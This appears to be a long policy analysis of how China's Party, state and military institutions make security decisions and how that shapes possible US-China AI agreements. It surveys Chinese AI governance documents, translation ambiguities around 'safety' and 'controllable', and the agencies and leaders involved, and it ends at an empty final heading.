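# How Chinese national-security decision-making shapes the prospects for AI agreements with the United States

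## How China makes security decisions and what AI agreements would ask of it

China and the United States compete in artificial intelligence and, since 2024, have also held official talks about its dangers. An AI agreement is any understanding between the two governments about AI, from a regular dialogue to a binding treaty. So far they have reached a few limited agreements. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi met President Donald Trump in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Whether Beijing would accept limits that required it to give something up depends on how its leaders see AI and on which of them can commit the country. Outsiders can observe neither directly, because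 the people who decide meet in private and publish only short summaries.

### The Party, the state and the army

The Chinese Communist Party rules China. In broad terms, as Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes it, the Party decides policy, the government implements it, and the military defends both Party and country. The military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), formally serves the Party and not the country. At every level, down to the small town, the Party's leader outranks the government's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

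The Politburo Standing Committee, seven men headed by Xi, is the Party's top body and decides the most important questions. Its members come from the roughly two dozen in the Politburo, who are drawn from the 205-member Central Committee. *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking* (Sun, 2016), which describes the system under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, assigns "strategically important" issues to the Standing Committee and gives relations with the United States as the example. The Standing Committee would also decide on any significant AI agreement.

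Under Hu Jintao, the Politburo Standing Committee worked largely by consensus. Party leaders had developed that practice after Mao Zedong's death to keep any one man from ruling alone, and Xi Jinping has dismantled much of it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Xi moved decisions from government bodies to Party commissions and gave his own preferences far more weight.

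Two of the Party's commissions matter most for security. The Central National Security Commission, which Xi set up in 2013 and chairs, coordinates security policy across the state. Carnegie Endowment's *China's National Security Commission* (2015) also described it as a conduit that can collect information from one department and pass it to others that need it. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands the PLA. By October 2026, purges had left it with only two members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also has a post in the military's internal discipline body; that month the Party promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which until then had no PLA representative left, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

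The ministries rank below the Party leadership, supplying it with information and drafts and carrying out its decisions. The Foreign Ministry talks to other governments, the Ministry of State Security runs intelligence and counter-intelligence, and several other agencies have roles in AI policy. The ministries belong to the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, is under a Party commission.

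In testimony to the USCC, Sun (2022) described how a security question moves through this structure. The process starts with reports from the agencies. Xi, as General Secretary of the Party, handles routine matters himself with the help of two senior advisers, one for foreign affairs and one who runs the office of the National Security Commission. Questions that need wider discussion go to the Standing Committee, the full Politburo, the Central Committee, or an enlarged meeting of the Central Committee. A proposal to exchange views on AI testing could probably be handled as routine business, but a cap on the size of Chinese models would need wider discussion because it would affect economic growth, military plans and relations with Washington.

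Xi Jinping chairs every body that would have to approve an AI agreement, so China could agree quickly, but the agreement would also be fragile. The USCC judged that the top leader can bend the norms of Chinese elite politics, such as retirement ages, and that they do little to constrain him. Nothing suggests that a promise to a foreign government would constrain him more. The USCC also found that centralisation improves coordination but makes it harder for leaders to correct mistakes. This would make an AI agreement harder to maintain, because the technology changes every few months and the agreement would need frequent correction.

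### Comprehensive national security

Comprehensive national security (总体国家安全观), Xi's doctrine of what the state must protect, treats political, economic, technological, military and other risks as security matters, with the Party's rule at the centre. It covers both a rumour that weakens trust in the leadership and a cyberattack on a power grid, and the rumour may well rank higher. This breadth has shifted work away from the army. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, the military had the main responsibility for protecting the country before 2013, and Xi has since reduced its role in countering external threats.

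State Security Minister Chen Yixin applied the doctrine to AI in September 2026. He warned that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security and expose weak points in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). One of the dangers, according to translator David Cowhig's summary in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), is persuasive, human-seeming text so cheap that an adversary could produce it on an industrial scale and use it against the Party's hold on power. American discussions of AI safety focus more on misuse by criminals and terrorists, and on loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese officials worry about these risks too. But the two governments can agree to discuss "risks" without agreeing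 on which ones, and a Chinese list that starts with political stability contains items that no American president could easily help with.

### What each kind of agreement would demand

The table orders the possible agreements by how much they would ask of China.

| Kind of agreement | What the two governments would do | What China would have to disclose or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Hold regular meetings on risks and benefits | Which dangers worry it, and which officials it trusts with the subject |
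| Notice of incidents | Warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Its habit of keeping failures secret, at short notice and under pressure |
| Shared testing practice | Compare how they examine models before release | Its testing methods, and through them some of what its models can do and what its testers miss |
| Limits on use | Promise not to use AI in certain ways, such as in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Some military or intelligence options, but no information |
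| Limits on development | Slow, cap or condition the building of more capable models | Part of its chance to catch up with American developers, and whatever growth or military advantage the missing models would have brought |
| Limits with inspection | Accept limits and let the other side check them | Access for foreigners, or for their instruments, to data centres, chip records, models and perhaps military systems |

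The two governments have worked mostly in the upper rows. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two official texts, which match almost word for word except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, and neither government limited the talks to such systems. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*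 (2026).

Limits on AI use exist only as statements of principle. One is the 2024 nuclear understanding. Bessent announced a broader one after the Shenzhen meeting, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither includes verification, a way for each side to check that the other complies.

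Neither the September texts on AI nor Bessent's remarks in November contain any limit on development. American reluctance is at least part of the reason. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and he has since opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Beijing has therefore not had to respond to a serious American offer of mutual limits on development, and analysts can only infer what it would say.

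How much such a limit would hurt China also depends on what China wants AI for. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Chinese policymakers care most about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government services, and care much less than American companies do about building a system that can do any mental task a person can. If he is right, a ceiling on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) might hurt Beijing less than Washington assumes. On the same podcast, R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, said that both sides use the idea of a race for their own ends but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", which suggests a ceiling could hurt Beijing more than Chan's view implies.

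The order in the table holds for agreements that both sides keep honestly and interpret strictly. A loose limit on use can demand less than a strict duty to report incidents, although notice of incidents stands two rows higher. If no Chinese leader wanted a machine to launch the country's nuclear weapons, China gives up very little by promising that none will. Telling Washington within hours that an AI system had run out of control inside a PLA unit would be much harder.

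### Reading a closed system

The Standing Committee and the two security commissions do not make their minutes public, so analysts rely on indirect evidence. In October 2026, for example, the Central Committee met behind closed doors for four days, and the official press published a summary at the end. To judge how far the purges had gone, Neil Thomas of Asia Policy calculated that 74 percent of members had attended, the lowest rate since Mao's time. The low attendance is good evidence of upheaval at the top, but analysts can infer little from it about what the attendees thought of any policy.

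Official statements are also a problem because their writers know who will read them. Chinese propaganda officials write separate narratives for domestic and foreign audiences and can coordinate with the Chinese experts who speak to foreign journalists and scholars, according to *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), testimony published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The testimony is old, but the caution still applies to any text on AI cooperation that appears first in English.

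Analysts deal with this partly by ranking sources. An official comment has more authority the higher its issuer ranks in the hierarchy, a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) takes from the China scholars Alice Miller and Michael Swaine. From the top down, the order is roughly as follows.

1. Party decisions and Politburo readouts (the official summaries of its meetings). CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, calls the report to the Party Congress, held every five years, arguably the most authoritative text in the system. It treats the Politburo's study sessions, at which an expert lectures the leaders on a chosen topic, as important signals of what they care about.
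2. Ministry texts. A regulation binds within the ministry's own field. A minister's signed article, such as Chen's on AI, carries his rank but orders nobody to do anything.
3. State media commentary, which varies a good deal. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, is highly authoritative, and CSIS notes that the paper reserves certain pen names for authoritative commentary. The *Global Times*, also Party-run, is a looser guide. In September it dismissed one American executive's proposal to contain Chinese AI as an "unrealistic delusion", as Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reported, and no policy follows from the phrase.
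4. State-linked institutes. Each has a parent, and the parent matters. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations belong to the Ministry of State Security and the China Institute of International Studies to the Foreign Ministry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China Research Source Sheet* (2017).
5. Individual scholars. Some advise officials and know a great deal. Their published views show what a person in China may say in public about the subject, and only sometimes what the leadership is considering.

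The most authoritative texts commit the most people, but they tend to be the vaguest, which limits their usefulness. A scholar may discuss in detail an inspection scheme that no minister has ever mentioned.

After the Shenzhen meeting, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Because the statement came from Xi through Xinhua, it has the highest authority available, and no Chinese official will now contradict it. But it doesn't specify which weapons or decisions it covers, or what either country must do. Bessent's version is much more specific, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". However, he gave it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree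 on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. His version is therefore evidence of what the American side believes it heard. If a researcher at a State Security institute had written the same sentence, it would show that the idea is acceptable for discussion inside the security system. If the Central Military Commission had issued it as an order to the PLA, it would be a real limit on use, because the army answers to that commission, but no such order is public.

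### Three readings

Analysts draw three main conclusions from this evidence. Some hold that Beijing will refuse any real limit as long as it believes it can catch up with the United States, and will meanwhile use talks to gain time and standing. Others think that Beijing is willing to accept limits and that Washington should take it at its word, since China has its own reasons to fear AI. One such reason, given by Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, is that powerful American cyber tools could leave Chinese networks exposed. A third group expects narrow agreements but doubts that either state could carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues this because, in both countries, the people who can test AI models are not the people with authority.

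## Policy documents: development, security and control

China's leaders have set out their aims for AI in a series of public documents since 2017. These documents can support all three readings, because nearly every one lists faster development and firmer control within a few lines of each other. They differ mainly in how much detail they give on each aim and in which body issued them.

### The main texts since 2017

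The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it deals with research, industry and talent. It also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, a formula officials still use, but set no limit on how capable an AI system could become.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for other governments. The Foreign Ministry published it on 20 October, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report by the Chinese state research academy CAICT, quotes the initiative's main line on risk, that countries should keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of the technology. In the initiative,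 Beijing also claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and objects to technological monopolies and one-sided sanctions that disrupt supply chains. This objection plainly refers to American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The most authoritative of these texts, the Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of July 2024, gives AI risk very little space. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, quote its pledge to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The pledge appears in a paragraph on public safety, near measures on food, medicines and biosecurity. A separate promise to improve the management of generative AI appears in the section on culture, among measures for online content. Neither specifies a regulator,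 a deadline or a particular danger.

Officials followed up the safety pledge. *AI Safety in China #19*, by Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, reports that high-level plans for public safety and emergencies included AI safety, and that national plans for technical standards included frontier risks. But the lower-level guidelines that a standards body later issued for responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

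The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. In the official readout, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but he said more about chips, basic software, research and applications. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured at the session. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that three months later, at a conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The Politburo had therefore heard from someone who takes that danger seriously, though it is not known whether he raised it with them.

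The State Council's national security white paper of May 2025 restated the doctrine of comprehensive national security and treated AI as one of many fields it covers. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025 expanded the 2023 principles into a list of proposals for international work. Concordia AI considered the safety proposals detailed but thought it was unclear how the plan would be implemented.

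The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, gives AI a large role in the economy. The Party's proposals for the plan, published the previous October, call for AI to spread through industry, culture, public services and social administration, and then for stronger governance through better laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules. Xi had used the same list at the April 2025 study session, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated it almost word for word to foreign reporters in September 2026. The repetition shows how quickly Xi's wording spreads through the Party and government. A spokesperson who repeats it is therefore not announcing anything new.

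Beijing's recent offers to other countries have a similar balance. In July 2026, the state planning commission published an action plan on AI cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi also spoke. One of the plan's eight headings is joint work on safety, and the others include data, affordable computing power, open-source software, talent and common standards, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly bulletin of 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a Chinese engineering centre for industrial security.

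### Two words that carry more than one meaning

Chinese has one word, 安全 (ānquán), for both safety and security. English speakers usually separate accidents and dangerous behaviour (safety) from attacks and enemies (security). The Chinese terms for "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "national security" all use 安全, so readers have to work out from context which meaning is intended.

Translators render 安全 as "safety" or "security", and their choices can differ even for the same document. The official English title of China's main guidance on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the state newspaper China Daily (2024) called the first version a framework on "artificial intelligence security". In July 2025, a group of Chinese companies and institutes used both words, translating the single 安全 in the Chinese title of their joint pledge as "Security and Safety", according to the bilingual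 text in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

"Controllable" (可控) also has more than one meaning. It can mean that people can direct and stop an AI system. In the common phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable", it means that China owns the technology and no foreign supplier can cut off its supply. Xi used both senses at the April 2025 study session when he said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and that the chips and software it runs on should be independent and controllable.

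Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun's remarks to foreign reporters in September 2026 illustrate both problems. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he said that Beijing gives equal weight to development and "security" and wants to "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". "Security" and "safe" translate the same Chinese word.

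If China put Guo's second phrase into an agreement with Washington, American officials would probably read it as a promise to test models for dangerous abilities and to keep people in charge of them. Chinese officials could comply with the same phrase by filtering political content and replacing American chips with Chinese ones. The second meaning of "controllable" would also complicate verification. If an American agency placed monitoring devices in a Chinese data centre, they might help prove that people controlled the AI there, but they would make the data centre less controllable in the second sense.

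Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" (失控), according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper separates two meanings, one in which a machine stops working according to its rules or to human wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that produces forbidden political content would fit the first meaning, but few people would say it fits the second.

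Western analysts disagree about how far Chinese usage has moved. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that the loose official idea of AI safety now includes international concerns, among them threats to human survival. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he found that the subject had risen among Beijing's priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned against assuming that Chinese and Western views are converging, because China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. These positions can both be right, because Chinese officials have added new dangers to their idea of AI safety without removing the old ones. An agreement that said only "AI safety" would therefore cover all of them.

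More specific wording would remove much of the ambiguity. For example, a promise that a named official must approve a certain kind of military action, or that operators must be able to shut a system down, means much the same in Chinese and English.

### What Framework 2.0 contains

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has published the fullest Chinese account of AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The first version appeared in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The CAC guided the work. Research institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a close reading of version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment.

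The framework pairs each risk with a technical countermeasure and adds broader measures for government. It sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms or poor data. Application risks come from the way people use it. Derivative risks are the technology's wider effects on jobs, energy use, education and ethics. TC260 added this third group in version 2.0, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

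**Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.** The drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They mean that terrorists or extremists could obtain knowledge that states have kept to themselves, not that AI systems could escape human control. They attribute the danger partly to systems that look up outside material while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model means giving it knowledge with military uses. The drafters propose leaving sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would slightly limit how developers build models, but China would apply the limit to itself and could drop it at will.

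Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Sheehan and Singer judge that Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The document's recommendation, that developers do more to assess how flaws spread, is weak. A stronger one would have hindered open release, a business strategy that the government has generally supported.

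**Loss of human control.** The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of human control first. It asks for human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Elsewhere, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official-style explainer of the framework, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes. All these measures concern how people operate an AI system, and none would stop a company from building a more capable one.

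**Risk grading.** TC260 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely. An agreement on frontier AI would need a threshold, and a shared scale could help the two governments set one. But the Chinese scale combines a system's abilities with its use, so a modest system that runs a power grid might get a higher grade than a far more capable one in a laboratory. TC260 also leaves the details to each industry's regulators. Ten days after releasing the document, it invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

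The framework covers nearly thirty risks but does not indicate which the Party would put first. There is some evidence elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The government's white paper on arms control, issued in the same period, mentioned AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses but omitted other weapons risks from AI.

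Framework 2.0 is not legally binding. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document of the committee. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they think China will probably turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 had drafted a plan for such standards within four months of version 1.0. Some of the standards that have since taken effect require labels on AI-generated content. Labeling fits the Party's long-standing concern with information, and it is little indication of how quickly rules on weapons knowledge or shutdown switches would follow.

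Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and that it did not lay the groundwork for "any specific international agreement on AI". TC260 did publish an official English translation, and version 2.0 calls for countries to share information on emerging AI threats. But TC260 launched it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, and at the UN General Assembly a week later, Chinese diplomats presented a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. If they are right, the worries in the framework are more likely to be sincere, but its remedies are less likely to be meant as an offer to other countries.

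### The 2026 revision

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again at Cybersecurity Week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. Xi was due in Washington later that month, and Guo cited the new version to foreign reporters the next day. But the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because the committee has released the framework during the same week every year.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more urgent than the passages quoted from version 2.0. It says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger and cleverer, which could overturn the existing balance between attack and defence. It also says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and it calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. A limit on development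 would address the concern about speed.

The principles that follow suggest a different conclusion. A single sentence includes instructions to give development and security equal weight, to treat the promotion of AI innovation as the first priority, and to take the prevention of risk as the starting point and the goal. Officials can therefore cite the priority on innovation to support releasing a model, or the emphasis on preventing risk to support holding it back.

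Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A commentary on a South Korean news site, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares the rules for them to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and its credentials end when it is taken out of service. The commentary also notes that TC260 lists supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI, which matters more for talks with Washington. Version 1.0 already contained a similar entry, so officials did not invent it as a bargaining point for the summit. Under China's own classification, American policy is a source of AI risk, so a Chinese negotiator could raise chip sales as a safety issue.

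### From domestic rules to foreign promises

China already regulates AI at home, but that does not necessarily mean it would accept similar duties abroad. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. American developers face no equivalent federal requirement. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier research that contrasts China's licensing of certain AI systems with an American approach based on prohibitions.

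The content of the assessment weakens the argument. TC260's technical document for it, from early 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. Assessors ask the model at least a thousand questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass easily and still help a skilled attacker break into a hospital network. More broadly, Sheehan and Singer also think control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

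The interim rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they regulate the release of models but not their training. A Chinese laboratory may build a far more capable model than its rivals and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. The frameworks mainly address private developers and users, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, a summary of version 1.0 in AGORA, an American database of AI rules. Neither the interim rules nor the frameworks cover the PLA.

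Newer rules deal more directly with the risks that an agreement with Washington might cover. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planners and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, believes would be the first in the world. If it requires tests for dangerous behaviour, the two governments will have something specific to compare. Beijing relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer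 Anthropic has advocated.

Some analysts already see the two systems converging. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement. It cites an American executive order of June 2026, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release, and a requirement to test for extreme risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on with Concordia AI. These examples suggest that experts in both countries would know what to discuss. But the American scheme is voluntary, the Chinese one comes from a laboratory, and neither government has yet obliged its developers to run such tests.

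Siddiqui and colleagues offer broader support for dialogue. They read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages and compared how each side describes the risks. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category except privacy, with strong overlap on topics such as transparency and reliability. The study leaves out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own people. It stops in spring 2024, before the first framework. It also measures only shared concerns, which are a reason to talk but don't show that both sides are willing to make sacrifices.

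China's domestic AI rules are better evidence of what Beijing can do than of what it would agree to. The Cyberspace Administration of China can make companies register, submit to tests and wait for permission, so a Chinese leader who accepted a limit on commercial models would have much of the means to enforce it. Using those powers to carry out an agreement with a rival is a separate decision, because China can quickly change its own rules if they cause problems, whereas breaking a promise to Washington would invite retaliation.

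### Do the documents rule out ceilings?

The wording of Chinese position papers does not rule out an enforceable ceiling on AI development. The 2023 Initiative, the most general of them, does not mention ceilings. It claims an equal right to develop AI and opposes barriers that one group of countries puts in another's way. A ceiling that froze the American lead would conflict with both principles, but one that applied equally to both countries might be compatible with them.

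Beijing's priorities are the reason to expect a refusal. Version 3.0 calls innovation the first priority, and the five-year plan depends on AI for growth. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". No document from the Party leadership proposes slowing down. But the United States has made no serious offer, so Beijing's silence is poor evidence that it would refuse one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives another explanation for the lack of firm limits, which applies to both countries. He argues that the language of a race makes governments treat regulation as a sacrifice and leaves international coordination with "toothless declarations of principle".

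The documents indicate that Beijing would want a limit to be multilateral. Guo said in September that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Governments signed the agreement creating it in July 2026. A private deal between Washington and Beijing on model size would fit badly with this language, although Xi could present one as a contribution to global governance.

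Chip controls would be harder to explain away. Beijing objects to American export controls but not to export controls on principle, since by October 2026 it had new AI export controls of its own. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* did not expect those controls to end the release of open-weight models. Under a ceiling that left the American controls in place, China would have to slow its own development while accepting what its own framework classes as a risk.

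## Institutions: who could commit China to limits

The CAC, which regulates generative AI, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. It cannot promise Washington that it will do so, and the Foreign Ministry, which can convey such a promise, has no power to order the CAC to carry it out. If the promise concerned dangerous capabilities in new models, both agencies would need outside help to identify them.

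Asia Society centered its mid-2026 study of the AI talks on this kind of mismatch, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". It argues that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced models have little power to act on what they find, while the agencies with power lack the specialists to run the tests. Suppose researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new Chinese model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. They could warn the developer or officials, but they could not stop the release. The CAC could, but its assessors look mainly for forbidden political content and might well have approved the model.

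Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain the deeper obstacles, but claims that weak institutions may stop leaders first when they do want to cooperate.

### Five functions and the bodies that perform them

Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions. The table sorts the main Chinese bodies in its study by function.

| Function | Main Chinese bodies | What they lack |
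|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the state research academy CAICT, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Power to delay or block a model |
| Security review | CAC, Ministry of Public Security, Ministry of State Security, the PLA for military risks | Specialists in testing frontier models, as far as outsiders can tell |
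| Industrial policy | National Development and Reform Commission (the state planners), industry ministry, science ministry | Responsibility for the dangers of frontier models |
| Diplomacy | Foreign Ministry, and the Commerce Ministry where trade or export controls are involved | Authority over the other agencies |
| Political authorisation | Xi, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party commissions | Technical knowledge of their own |

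Several of these bodies have overlapping responsibilities. For example, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security both police online security, and both can claim responsibility for AI. The CAC also has close ties to the Party's propaganda work. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, was a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department when Asia Society wrote, which helps explain why political content dominates the CAC's assessments.

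The state planners have gained influence over AI policy, but they work mainly on data centres, chips and investment. If they took charge of an agreement with Washington, they would have authority over the economy but little experience with dangerous models.

China's technical institutes are more capable than their low rank suggests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and other institutes test models too. But they seem to lack the connections that make such testing useful to a government. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with leading developers as American testers do, or that they have the links with biosecurity experts and the police needed to test models under classified conditions.

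This finding rests on public sources. A secret testing unit inside the PLA or the Ministry of State Security would not appear in them, so China may have more expertise than the map shows. But American officials could hardly build a working relationship with a unit that Beijing did not acknowledge.

### The leaders above the agencies

When agencies disagree, someone senior has to settle the matter. Asia Society identifies four leaders below Xi whose responsibilities cover most of AI policy. All four still held their leadership seats in autumn 2026.

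**Cai Qi** is the leader most likely to hear about AI as a danger. He ranks fifth in the Party and sits on the Standing Committee. He also holds positions in the Central National Security Commission and in the Party commission that oversees the CAC, so a warning from the regulator can reach the top quickly through him. In June 2026 he took over the Central Party School, which trains senior officials (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*). *시진핑 최측근 차이치 중앙당교 교장 겸임…“2인자로 위상 높아져* (이, 2026) named him at that time as director of the Party's General Office, the post that makes him Xi's chief of staff. TASS's *Chinese Politburo Standing Committee member greets Putin at Shenzhen airport* listed him as a member of both the Standing Committee and the Party Secretariat when the two met on 18 November.

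**Ding Xuexiang**, ranked sixth in the Party and executive vice premier, oversees economic planning, public finance and science. He helps coordinate state programmes in AI and semiconductors through the Central Science and Technology Commission. He was still vice premier when he visited Singapore on 22 November, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore*.

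**He Lifeng**, a vice premier and Politburo member, runs finance and the trade negotiations with the United States. He led the Chinese team that met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides also discussed AI there. That gives him a chance to bargain over AI alongside tariffs and chips. But he is not on the Standing Committee and does not oversee the CAC, the security services or the PLA.

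**Zhang Guoqing**, also a vice premier and Politburo member, manages industry. Through the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, he influences computing infrastructure, hardware standards and the rules on foreign AI chips in state systems. In Shanghai in November, he urged companies to turn research into products faster, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026).

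Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design". Since the 2022 Party Congress, Xi has divided the work among senior leaders so that none controls all of AI policy. Cai would probably see a limit on AI first as a security measure, while Ding and Zhang would have to answer for any lost growth and investment. This is an inference from their jobs, since none of the four has said publicly which limits he would support.

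The study's claims about informal influence need similar caution. It reports, without citing a source, that He Lifeng's network still has influence inside the state planning commission, which is formally under Ding. Formal posts are easier to confirm, but the people holding them may change with the next Party Congress, due in 2027. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years to produce anything substantial, so the leaders who approve an agreement may not be the ones who carry it out.

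### Why the Foreign Ministry cannot bind the rest

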